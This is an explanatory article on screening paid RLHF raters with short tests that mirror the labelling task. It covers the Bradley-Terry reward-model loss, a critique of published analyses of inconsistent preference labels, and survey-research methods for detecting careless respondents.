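# Screening human raters for RLHF with short tests that mirror the labelling task

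## Human feedback, reward models and careless raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. People compare some of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model then trains to score well on those predictions. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) recount in *RLHF Deciphered*, and later on the large language models behind chatbots. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being funny, because most people can still tell which of two jokes is funnier.

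Raters, also known as annotators, labellers or crowdworkers, are paid to make these comparisons, at widely varying rates. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a study of how well chatbots adapt to individual users, paid about $18 an hour through the recruitment site Prolific. Recruiters for AI labs were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At either rate, a rater can click through without reading, and those answers go into the training data with everyone else's. Psychologists who run surveys have long had the same problem and have developed ways to detect it. An obvious option is to give raters a short test that copies the labelling job and assign work only to those who pass.

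### One label, from the screen to the trained model

A rater typically sees a prompt and two responses side by side and marks which response is better. The rater may also mark how much better it is. In Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that trainers then discard this detail and record only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected". This record, called a preference label, is purely relative, so it can be a good label even when both responses are wrong, as long as the chosen one is less wrong.

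The best-known published example of training reward models on human rankings is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and asked them to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so one careless ranking could produce 36 unreliable labels. OpenAI combined all the contractors' labels into a single dataset, covering about 33,000 prompts, and trained its reward models on it.

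That model is the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the score r. To connect scores with labels, engineers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. Equal scores give a probability of exactly one half. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give about 0.82.

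Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. For each label, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. The adjustment to the gap between the scores is proportional to 0.18 for the expected label, A, and to 0.82 for the surprising one, B. A mistaken label on a pair like this, where the reward model already scores one response well above the other, therefore moves the gap about four and a half times as much as a correct label would. The loss does not depend on who gave the label or how long that person looked at the screen.

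In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it began. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, and no human labelled any of the responses. The raters' comparisons affected the language model only through the reward model's scores.

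### What counts as careless

Careless responding means answering without reading the content, or without making the effort that an accurate answer needs. Ward and Meade (2023) use nearly the same definition in their review *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*. In the white paper *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025) prefer the term "insufficient effort responding", and also list "random responding" and "participant inattention". They put notable carelessness at 5% to 15% of survey responses, and add that many more people are careless for part of a survey. Those figures come from questionnaires, and paid raters may do better or worse. But partial carelessness surely occurs among raters too, since someone who labels for hours has plenty of time to lose attention.

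*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) turns the idea into a simple model of a preference label. The rater pays attention to each item with probability h. An attentive rater chooses A with the true preference probability p, and an inattentive one chooses A half the time. The chance of a label for A is then hp + (1 − h)/2. For the earlier pair, where p is 0.82, that chance falls to 0.72 if the rater pays attention 70% of the time.

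Treating a careless rater as a coin flip is a simplification. Bowling and colleagues note that some careless respondents give the same answer to every question. For a rater, that might mean always choosing the response on the left, which amounts to a coin flip if the software shuffles the order. But a rater who always picks the longer response, to avoid reading either, produces labels with a pattern that a reward model can learn.

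Disagreement alone doesn't show that raters are careless. The InstructGPT raters had passed a screening test and received training, and any two of them still agreed only 72.6% of the time. An attentive rater may also give a poor label because they have no settled preference to report, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

### Before, during and after the work

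A lab can look for careless raters at three moments, and recent projects have used all of them.

Researchers can screen raters before assigning them the work. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback cheaply, five student authors labelled a shared set of response pairs, then gave 25 qualification pairs to candidate raters and admitted the 16 who agreed with them most. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, also began with a qualification test. Its attention checks were instructed items, which state the answers to select and so reveal whether a person is reading. The researchers rejected one candidate who got two of three checks right, short of the required 80%. They rejected another who passed the checks but whose answers on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively barely matched anyone else's (an average kappa of 0.13,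 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With attention checks alone, they would have admitted this candidate. The results don't show whether the candidate was careless or simply saw the comments differently.

Checks during the work catch people who pass a test and then stop trying. The TikTok study kept mixing instructed items into the later rounds, about three per hundred comments in the main round, and all six remaining raters got them all right. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected judgements of posts about well-being, put three instructed items in each bundle of 30 posts and dropped a rater's answers for the bundle after two failures. A check can also be a gold item, an ordinary labelling item whose answer the researchers have fixed in advance.

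Data cleaning happens after the labels are collected. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked raters what an AI agent should and should not disclose, and required a written reason for each answer. An AI model flagged vague reasons, people reviewed the raters with many flags, and the team deleted all the data from raters it confirmed as poor. Commercial buyers clean data on a larger scale. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

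Deleting careless raters' data is expensive because the lab has already paid for it. Bowling and colleagues add that deletion can skew the remaining sample, since careless people differ from careful ones in personality. A test before the work could skew the sample too, but it is attractive mostly because it costs little. Five minutes of a rater's time costs $1.50 at $18 an hour, and about $33 at the rate for attorneys. The drawback is that candidates who want the job have every reason to concentrate during a five-minute test, even if they would be careless later.

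### A test that copies the job

A mirror-task test is a short test that raters take before the paid work. Its items have known answers and copy the format and instructions of the labelling job. The name is not an established term. Researchers generally write "qualification" or "screening test", but those terms also cover tests that don't resemble the job, such as a grammar quiz.

One test item might use a pair of responses adapted from Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Raters would see the same screen they will use in the paid work, with the instruction to choose the response that better does what the user asked. The prompt is "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." Response A describes the ocean competently in a sentence or two, with ordinary capital letters. Response B has the same content and nearly the same wording but no capitals, so it is the correct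 choice.

The item is easy for anyone who reads the prompt. A rater who skips the prompt and glances at the responses has no reason to choose B, since neither length nor tone indicates the answer, and may well choose A because it looks tidier. By contrast, a rater can pass an instructed item such as "select the first option" by learning to scan for that kind of sentence and reading nothing else. Lambert presents the pair as an example of training data that a computer can label without human help, not as a test item, but the same property is useful in a test because a few lines of code can check the answer key.

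A rater who guesses will get this kind of item right half the time, so a test needs several. The item also checks reading more than judgement. A lawyer who spots the missing capitals may still be poor at telling a sound legal argument from a slick one. The 25 pairs in *AlpacaFarm* were closer to the real work in that respect, though the "right" answers were its authors' preferences.

A few minutes of test work can predict whose labels would degrade the reward model only if three conditions hold. Raters who score higher on the test must also tend to take more care in the paid work, that care must affect their labels, and the difference in labels must be large enough to matter to a model trained on everyone's.

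For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without a screening test, to see whether outsiders would also like the model. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. This is weak evidence against screening, because the test selected for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill in spotting harmful outputs, not for care, and because two raters can agree and both be wrong. Still, it shows that raters who have passed a test do not always score higher on agreement, the most common measure of label quality.

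### Tracing a fault back to a rater

Testing raters is useful because a lab cannot easily tell from a finished model whose labels helped. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, rule out judging raters this way for language models because the later stages of training mix datasets from many sources, human and AI. InstructGPT already combined a great deal of ordinary text, example answers written by contractors, and a reward model trained on 40 people's comparisons. The sources are even harder to separate in current models. The training data listed in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models.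 If such a model flatters its users, the fault could lie with a few raters, most of them, or an AI judge.

Examining the reward model alone only partly narrows down the source of a problem. The usual check is to hold back some labels and count how often the reward model predicts them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that if the held-back labels come from the same raters, this check can't detect a fault those raters share, because the test labels contain it too. Random carelessness would at least lower the accuracy, but the lower accuracy wouldn't show that carelessness was the cause.

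A lab could also retrain the reward model with some raters left out. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar when they divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of the omitted group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training data. Five groups were enough to test how well the reward model generalized to new raters, which was the aim. Grading 40 individual raters this way would take 40 rounds of training, each leaving out only about a fortieth of the labels, and one person's effect could easily be lost in the ordinary variation between runs.

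Influence functions are the best reason to think that the effects of individual labels may be traceable. An influence function estimates how a model's errors on a trusted set of examples would change if one training label counted for slightly more, without the expense of retraining the model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a reward model trained on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. People checked the 100 labels with the most harmful estimates and found that 47 were wrong, against 13 in a random hundred. A lab could rank raters by adding up the estimates for each rater's labels, but it would first need the trusted examples. Fifty were enough in some tests, but they had to resemble the training data: with examples from a different dataset, the method's score for detecting biased labels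 fell from 0.8 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. The estimates also apply only to the reward model, not the finished AI, and a lab can compute them only for labels it has already bought.

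## What makes a preference label bad, and which causes a test can catch

Suppose a user asks a chatbot: "My employer hasn't paid my last month's wages. What should I do?" Response A is full of sympathy and tells the user to keep the company's laptop until the money arrives. Response B explains how to file a wage claim. Raters are instructed to choose the response that will help more in practice. Most choose B, because keeping the laptop could get the user into legal trouble, but six choose A.

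One of the six clicked on the left-hand response without reading either. Another read both with care but didn't know that keeping the laptop was risky. A third overlooked the words "in practice" and chose the kinder response. A fourth had no preference but had to choose one. A fifth liked the sympathy in A and the detail in B, happened to give more weight to the sympathy, and might choose B tomorrow. The sixth understood both the law and the instructions, and believes that an unpaid worker should keep the laptop anyway. Only one of them was careless, but all six leave the same record for the reward model, with A chosen and B rejected.

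### What known answers can and cannot reveal

A test with known answers is best at catching inattention. The remedy is to reject a candidate who isn't paying attention, or to discard the labels of a rater whose attention lapses only after the test.

A test can also catch lack of skill, but only if its items require that skill, which the all-lowercase ocean item does not. The remedy is to train the rater or send the legal items to lawyers. Rejecting the rater would be wasteful, since someone who can't assess a wage claim may still be excellent at judging wedding speeches.

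It takes several items to tell a candidate who has misread the instructions from a careless one. A careless candidate's errors fall anywhere, while a candidate who thinks kindness is the criterion fails every item in which kindness and usefulness conflict, and passes the rest. A test therefore needs a few items on which the likely misreadings lead to a different answer from the intended reading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They recommend concrete rubrics with examples, or separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. A lab can correct one candidate's misreading in a minute, but if half the candidates make the same mistake, it should rewrite the instructions. Showing an item twice won't reveal a misreading, because the rater will probably misread the instructions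 the same way both times.

Test items with known answers reveal very little about whether raters lack a preference or build one on the spot. An item has a known answer only when there is a good reason to prefer one response, so the test leaves out items that give raters nothing to go on. A candidate can get full marks and then be assigned many such items in the real work, such as comparisons between greetings. A lab has to repeat an item later to detect a missing preference, and reword it to detect one built on the spot. The remedy for both problems is to change the task rather than replace the rater. The lab can drop items that nobody could care about, add an "unsure" button, ask about one quality at a time, or tell raters which quality takes priority.

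The sixth rater's label isn't bad, but a test may still catch it. A lab that takes its answer key from a majority vote on contested items will turn people away for their opinions. This is one kind of false rejection, the loss of a rater whose labels would have been good. A lab can avoid it by testing only on items whose answers follow from facts or from the instructions. The wage question would be a poor test item because a wrong answer could come from any of the six causes. In the paid work, the lab should keep labels like the sixth rater's and decide openly how much weight to give minority views.

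### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues think RLHF researchers have worked hard on combining people's preferences but too little on checking that those preferences exist. Their argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same policy question months apart, many gave answers that were almost uncorrelated. He called these answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that even people who engage with a question often form a preference only as they answer. For instance, they may choose A over B but then rate B higher.

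Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this literature to sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude carries no information, so the lab should exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference carries a weak signal that depends on wording and context, so the lab should ask better questions. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the task, such as confusion about the scale or a different reading of the criteria, so the lab should fix the task or screen the raters. A genuine preference is stable over time and across wordings, and belongs in the training data even when it is unpopular. Inattention and misread instructions count as measurement artifacts. Lack of skill has no category of its own, though Ghafouri and colleagues note that people without the relevant expertise may produce non-attitudes when asked how dangerous a technical request is.

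To find out how common unstable answers are, they reanalysed two public data sets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), about 1,400 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two replies at each later turn. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). The prompts are requests that someone might send to an AI, and the data set contains no AI responses.

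Ghafouri and colleagues call a pair of similar items inconsistent if one rater's scores for them differ by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, or 19.9% of those they compared, and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms, or 35.7%. In an appendix that draws on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, the median rater's inconsistency rate is 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The 56.4% looks mostly like the rate at which people found one model's answer clearly better than another's, although taken literally it means that the typical PRISM participant contradicts themselves more often than not. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical replies. In the other 71, the participant gave different scores to different replies, as the task asked. The wider pool of 43,933 pairs probably has the same problem on a larger scale. The totals that Kirk and colleagues report work out at about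 3.75 replies per opening message, and matching up different models' replies to the same opening message would alone produce between 42,000 and 44,100 pairs. This is an inference from the counts, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't break the pool down.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt is worse than the other, so a gap of 15 points may be correct. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this in a stricter count and find 78 inconsistent cases out of 673, or 11.6%.

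Slider scores also make preference labels look less consistent than they are. A rater who gives one response 80 on Monday and 60 on Tuesday is inconsistent under the 15-point rule, but will prefer it both times to a response they score 30. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider adds noise because it is harder to use than a simple choice.

### Forty-four identical replies

The best evidence for non-attitudes comes from 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. For each case, Ghafouri and colleagues judged, among other things, whether the reply was clearly good or bad and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

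They classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. In one, a user wrote "Hello", the model answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same person scored that exchange 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences. For example, one participant gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four were measurement artifacts, including a reply that only repeated the user's message and got 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The last case looked like a genuine preference that hadn't settled.

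The 57% is a share of 44 cases chosen because they were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical replies got similar scores, so a lab can't use the figure to estimate what proportion of its labels lack a preference.

Some of the 44 may not be repeat measurements. After the opening message, PRISM shows two replies from one model side by side, and these can easily be identical when the user has only said thank you. A participant who sees two identical replies could push one slider up just to pick a winner. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants' scores for chosen and rejected replies differ by about 28 points, while an AI judge's scores for the same replies differ by only about 5. The judge may be missing what people care about, but people may also be spreading their scores to mark a choice.

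The line between non-attitudes and carelessness is also less firm than the classification suggests. One of the 25 was an accurate, helpful explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find). The same person scored it 89 one time and 15 the other, and the 15 was a mistake. A gold item pairing that explanation with a wrong one might well have caught this rater.

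### How much inattention explains

A test with known answers would probably reduce inconsistency caused by inattention, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone can't explain their results. Li and colleagues had placed three instructed items among the PluriHarms prompts and excluded the 8 people out of 108 who failed any of them. The remaining raters gave an average score of 92 to three plainly harmful prompts and 6.6 to three harmless ones. Yet some of them gave very different scores to reworded versions of the same request. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Ghafouri and colleagues reason that inattention should also have affected scores on the plainly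 harmful and harmless prompts.

The breakdown by pair supports their explanation, at least over random clicking. On two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% did, and on the reactor pair, 24% did. Two random marks on a 100-point slider land more than 30 points apart about half the time. If one rater in ten had clicked at random, that would explain the whole 5% on the Goldman Sachs questions but leave most of the inconsistency on the technical pairs unexplained.

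Skimming is harder to rule out. A rater who only looks for alarming words will score a question about car bombs high and a question about résumés low, and so pass the clear cases. But the same rater could easily change their score when a rewording swaps one technical phrase for another. Three instructed items are a weak filter, since someone who isn't reading a fifth of the time will still pass all three about half the time. Raters may also lack the skill to judge the prompts, since few people recruited online know what boron does in a reactor. And the two reactor prompts may not have been equivalent to readers, because the raters as a group scored one 15 points higher than the other.

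The second half of the reply concerns PRISM, where inconsistent scores for greetings were classified as non-attitudes and those for value-laden content mostly as constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues find this pattern hard to reconcile with inattention, but much of it comes from their own method, because they used the type of content to help classify each case. It is fair to conclude that inattention explains part of the inconsistency in these data, but nobody has measured how much.

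### Measuring inconsistency without repeated items

Most data sets never show a rater the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no repeats, the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and a prompt counted towards a theme only if all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, the ratio is

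inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same size from that rater's scores

The variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing by the variance in the rater's own random groups adjusts for the fact that some people use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary about as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a lower ratio as a sign of more valid preferences.

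Most raters had an average ratio somewhat below 1. Those with higher ratios tended to judge the prompts less harmful (the correlation between ratio and average harm score was −0.65). When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio, the less consistent half scored the prompts about 13 points lower. They conclude that inconsistency doesn't cancel out in the average, and that a lab that weights all raters equally will get labels that are too permissive.

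The ratio can make attentive raters look inconsistent, because prompts within one theme differ by design in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from 0.0 (benign) to 1.0 (unambiguously harmful), and selected 150 prompts across that range. A theme about weapons could include a question about the legal steps for buying a gun and a request for help buying one illegally. An attentive rater should score these far apart, which raises the ratio. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions a gun gets a ratio close to zero and counts as highly consistent.

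The link between inconsistency and leniency could arise in the same way, even if no rater is inconsistent. A strict rater might consistently give 100 to every prompt at level 0.4 or above and 0 to the rest, while a lenient rater does the same with a cutoff of 0.7. Li and colleagues aimed for 18% of prompts below 0.4 and 18% at 0.7 or above, so the two raters' scores would vary equally over the full set. But in a theme with five prompts at levels 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the strict rater gives 100 to all of them, for a ratio of 0, and the lenient rater gives three 0s and two 100s, for a ratio of about 2. In a theme that ran from 0.2 to 0.6, the positions would be reversed, so the explanation works only if the themes lean towards harmful prompts. That seems likely for themes with names like "child harm", but it would need checking.

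The six clear-cut prompts in PluriHarms, which are in effect gold items, allowed a fairer test. If raters with high ratios also did worse on those prompts, the ratio would be tracking bad judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### What the 18.6% counts

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their main text that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded the majority verdict, using a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

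Keeping only the consistent raters flips the labels on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 11.3%, which is the better estimate for filtering. The headline figure of 18.67% matches 28 out of 150, the sum of those 17 flips and the 11 from removing the consistent raters. If that is its source, it adds the effects of keeping and removing the same raters, and no lab would do both. Seventeen flips among about 91 prompts would give nearly the same percentage, but the appendix mentions no such subset.

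Even that needs a comparison with the number of flips expected from chance, which random halves of the raters would show but the paper doesn't report. PluriHarms is weighted by design towards borderline prompts, with 64% meant to fall between levels 0.4 and 0.6, and on a borderline prompt almost any change of raters can tip a vote among five. A flip isn't necessarily a correction either. If the ratio mainly separates strict raters from lenient ones, filtering by it discards people for their values, and the new verdicts are merely stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say that how such filtering affects a reward model is an open question.

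### Whether screening is ruled out

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from rater characteristics, including age, education, income, politics and psychological traits, but nothing predicted it well. They found a continuous spread of raters, with no separate cluster of bad ones. They conclude that this "rules out simple screening strategies" and that inconsistency isn't simply due to bad annotators.

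The evidence supports the narrower claim that a lab shouldn't screen raters by demographics or personality. Similarly, age and education are poor predictors of how well someone drives, so licensing authorities test candidates in a car. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't try a sample of the work itself as a predictor, which is what a mirror-task test uses. The continuous spread doesn't rule out such a test, since driving ability is presumably continuous too, but it does mean that any pass mark will let in some poor raters and turn away some good ones.

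The ratio is also an unpromising target for prediction. In the model for PluriHarms, differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variation in the ratio that the traits leave unexplained, while differences between themes account for about half. This is what one would expect if the ratio mostly reflected how much the prompts within each theme vary in harm. Li and colleagues had already removed every rater who failed an instructed item. Their entry test, two questions on English literacy and reading comprehension, removed none of the 202 applicants.

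The PluriHarms data would allow a more direct check. Each person scored 150 prompts in random order, so a researcher could grade each person's first 20 scores against the harm levels that Li and colleagues intended. The researcher could then see whether that grade predicts how well the person tells harmful prompts from harmless ones in the other 130.

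## How survey researchers detect careless respondents

The instructed items in PluriHarms are among the tools that psychologists and survey researchers have developed to find careless respondents. They need these tools because most questionnaires have no answer key. When someone strongly agrees with "I talk a lot", a researcher can't tell whether the person is talkative or clicked without reading. So researchers either add a few questions that have a correct answer, or search the ordinary answers for patterns that an attentive person would be unlikely to produce.

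### Questions with a correct answer

Instructed items are the easiest checks to write. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, put four of them into a personality survey on several recruitment sites, including Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. One was "Choose strongly disagree for this item". Kay counted anyone who got at least two of the four wrong as careless. On a five-point scale, a person clicking at random has about a 3% chance of passing.

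An instructional manipulation check puts an instruction inside a longer passage, where someone who skims will miss it. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used one in *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*. The passage opens with a claim about what a person's favourite colour reveals, then tells the respondent to ignore the question and tick all five colours. Someone who skims it will tick only their favourite colour.

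Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (*Instructional manipulation checks*, 2009) introduced the tool to increase statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. People who don't follow instructions add noise, which makes the effect harder to see. Brühlmann, Petralito and colleagues (*The quality of data collected online*, 2020) measured the gain in an experiment, though with a wider set of checks. Each participant saw one of two versions of an online shop, one designed to look more trustworthy. Trust ratings differed by 0.57 standard deviations between the versions in the full sample, and by 0.80 after the researchers dropped everyone they had classed as careless.

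Absurd items, also called bogus or infrequency items, are statements that nobody should agree with, such as "I have 17 fingers" or "I have never brushed my teeth". Agley and colleagues asked people whether they had travelled to or done business in Latveria, a country that exists only in Marvel comics. An absurd item has the same form as the real items around it, so respondents can't find it by scanning the page for commands. The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes an open database of more than 660 such items, including newer ones that are harder to recognise as checks.

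One or two absurd items are not enough to detect careless respondents. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) tested detection tools in five experiments that deliberately induced carelessness. In the first, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself as a candidate for non-commissioned officer, then rated his personality on 60 items. The researchers told some conscripts to answer accurately and others to finish the questionnaire as quickly as possible without being caught, either from the start or only for the last third.

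The researchers scored each tool by the probability that a randomly chosen careless person looks more suspicious on it than a randomly chosen careful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. Three absurd items scored 0.76 for people who were careless throughout and 0.66 for those who were careless only at the end. In a later experiment, eight absurd items scored between 0.89 and 0.98. In another, eight instructed items scored 0.84 and 0.75. Goldammer and colleagues therefore recommend using at least eight absurd items and being cautious with instructed ones. The ranking of the two is tentative because no experiment used both on the same people. Eight extra items are also a lot to add to a short survey.

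### Speed and repetition

Researchers can use response time to detect careless respondents without adding any questions. A common rule, dating back to Huang and colleagues (2012), treats less than two seconds per item as too fast to be genuine. By that rule, a 60-item questionnaire takes at least two minutes to answer honestly.

The two-second rule, which flags people who average less than two seconds per item, works only if researchers apply it to short stretches of a survey. In *Careless responding in questionnaire measures*, Goldammer, Annen and colleagues (2020) gave 359 conscripts a questionnaire about their platoon leaders and told one group to pick answers at random on every other page. When they averaged each person's time over the whole questionnaire, the rule caught nobody, because someone who spends eight seconds per item on the careful pages and one second on the rest still averages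 4.5 seconds. When they applied the rule to the random-answer pages alone, it caught between 33% and 79% of the random responders, depending on the page, and wrongly flagged at most 2% of careful people.

Setting a cutoff for response times is harder outside an experiment. Rettig and Blom (2024) note that very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but that researchers have struggled to find a cutoff that separates attentive from inattentive respondents. Brühlmann and colleagues looked for a cluster of suspiciously fast people among their 394 participants, found none, and flagged nobody for speed, although their other checks suggested that almost half the sample was careless. A timer also can't distinguish someone who is reading from someone who has stepped away.

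A second clue that requires no extra questions is a long run of identical answers. Researchers count each respondent's longest run and often set the cutoff at half the items. In the 44-item personality test that Brühlmann and colleagues used, 25 people crossed that cutoff, and 18 of them gave the same answer to all 44 items. Some of the items are worded in opposite directions, so those 18 people contradicted themselves repeatedly.

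A respondent can avoid long runs by switching between neighbouring options. To catch this, researchers calculate the standard deviation of a person's answers, which they call intra-individual response variability. In an example from Goldammer and colleagues' 2020 paper, ten 4s and ten 5s in any order produce a value of 0.51, while five 3s, ten 4s and five 5s produce 0.73. A very low value suggests the person wasn't distinguishing between the items.

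### Answers that don't fit together

Contradictory pairs test whether a person's answers make sense as a set. Kay wrote or collected 27 pairs of statements with opposite meanings. Suppose two people answer four of those pairs on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Pair of items | Attentive person | Careless person |
|---|---|---|
| "I talk a lot" / "I rarely talk" | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
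| "I get upset easily" / "It takes a lot to upset me" | 2, 4 | 5, 5 |
| "I sleep soundly" / "I find it hard to get a good night's rest" | 4, 2 | 4, 5 |
| "I like order" / "I crave chaos" | 1, 5 | 5, 5 |

The researcher correlates the first answers in each person's column with the second ones. The attentive person's correlation is −1, because each high answer comes with a low one. The careless person's is about +0.58. One pair is not conclusive, since someone might like order on one day and crave chaos on another, but a positive correlation over many pairs is hard to explain if the person was reading the items.

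Researchers can also use the data to choose the pairs, by taking items whose answers correlate at more than 0.6 in either direction across the sample. Another version, personal reliability, splits the items for each trait into two halves and checks whether a person's scores on them match. For example, someone who scores high on one half of the extraversion items should also score high on the other. In the conscripts' ratings of the video, a version that averaged many random splits was among the best single tools. It detected people who were careless only in the last third almost as well as those who were careless throughout, scoring 0.86 and 0.88 respectively.

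Outlier distance compares a person with everyone else. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how far each answer is from the average and how the items normally go together. With only two items, the formula for its square is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the person's answers, in standard deviations above or below the average, and r is the correlation between the items. Take two statements about enjoying parties that correlate at 0.8. A person one standard deviation above average on both has a D² of about 1.1. A person one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other has a D² of 10. Neither answer is unusual, but hardly anyone gives both. In practice, researchers calculate the distance over all the items at once and flag the people with the largest values.

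This measure scored 0.94 in the 2020 experiment, the same as personal reliability. It depends on most people in the sample being careful, because they set the average. In the 2024 experiments, Goldammer and colleagues made sure the careful group set the standard, which a researcher with an ordinary survey can't do. They warn that without this, the measure may flag the careful people instead.

The last method is to ask participants whether the researchers should use their data. Brühlmann and colleagues did this at the end of their survey, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect payment. Only 22 of the 394 participants said no, and the other checks had marked 18 of those 22 as careless. But 90% of the people marked as careless said their data were fine. Researchers can therefore believe someone who says no, but they learn very little when someone says yes.

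Because the tools catch different people, Curran (2016), in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, recommends using several in series, so that a respondent must pass them all. This also increases the number of careful respondents who are wrongly flagged. Goldammer and colleagues (2020) combined five tools, each set to flag 5% of careful respondents. The combination caught 96% of careless respondents and wrongly flagged 21% of careful ones. With each tool set to flag only 1% of careful respondents, the combination caught 75% and wrongly flagged 4%.

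### How common carelessness is

In an influential 2012 paper, Meade and Craig estimated that 10% to 12% of respondents to an online survey were careless. Curran's review gives about 10% as the best guess. Later studies have often found more. *Why don’t we care more about carelessness?* (2020) reports signs of carelessness in nearly a quarter of one sample, and Goldammer and colleagues (2020) identified a third of the respondents in an ordinary survey as careless.

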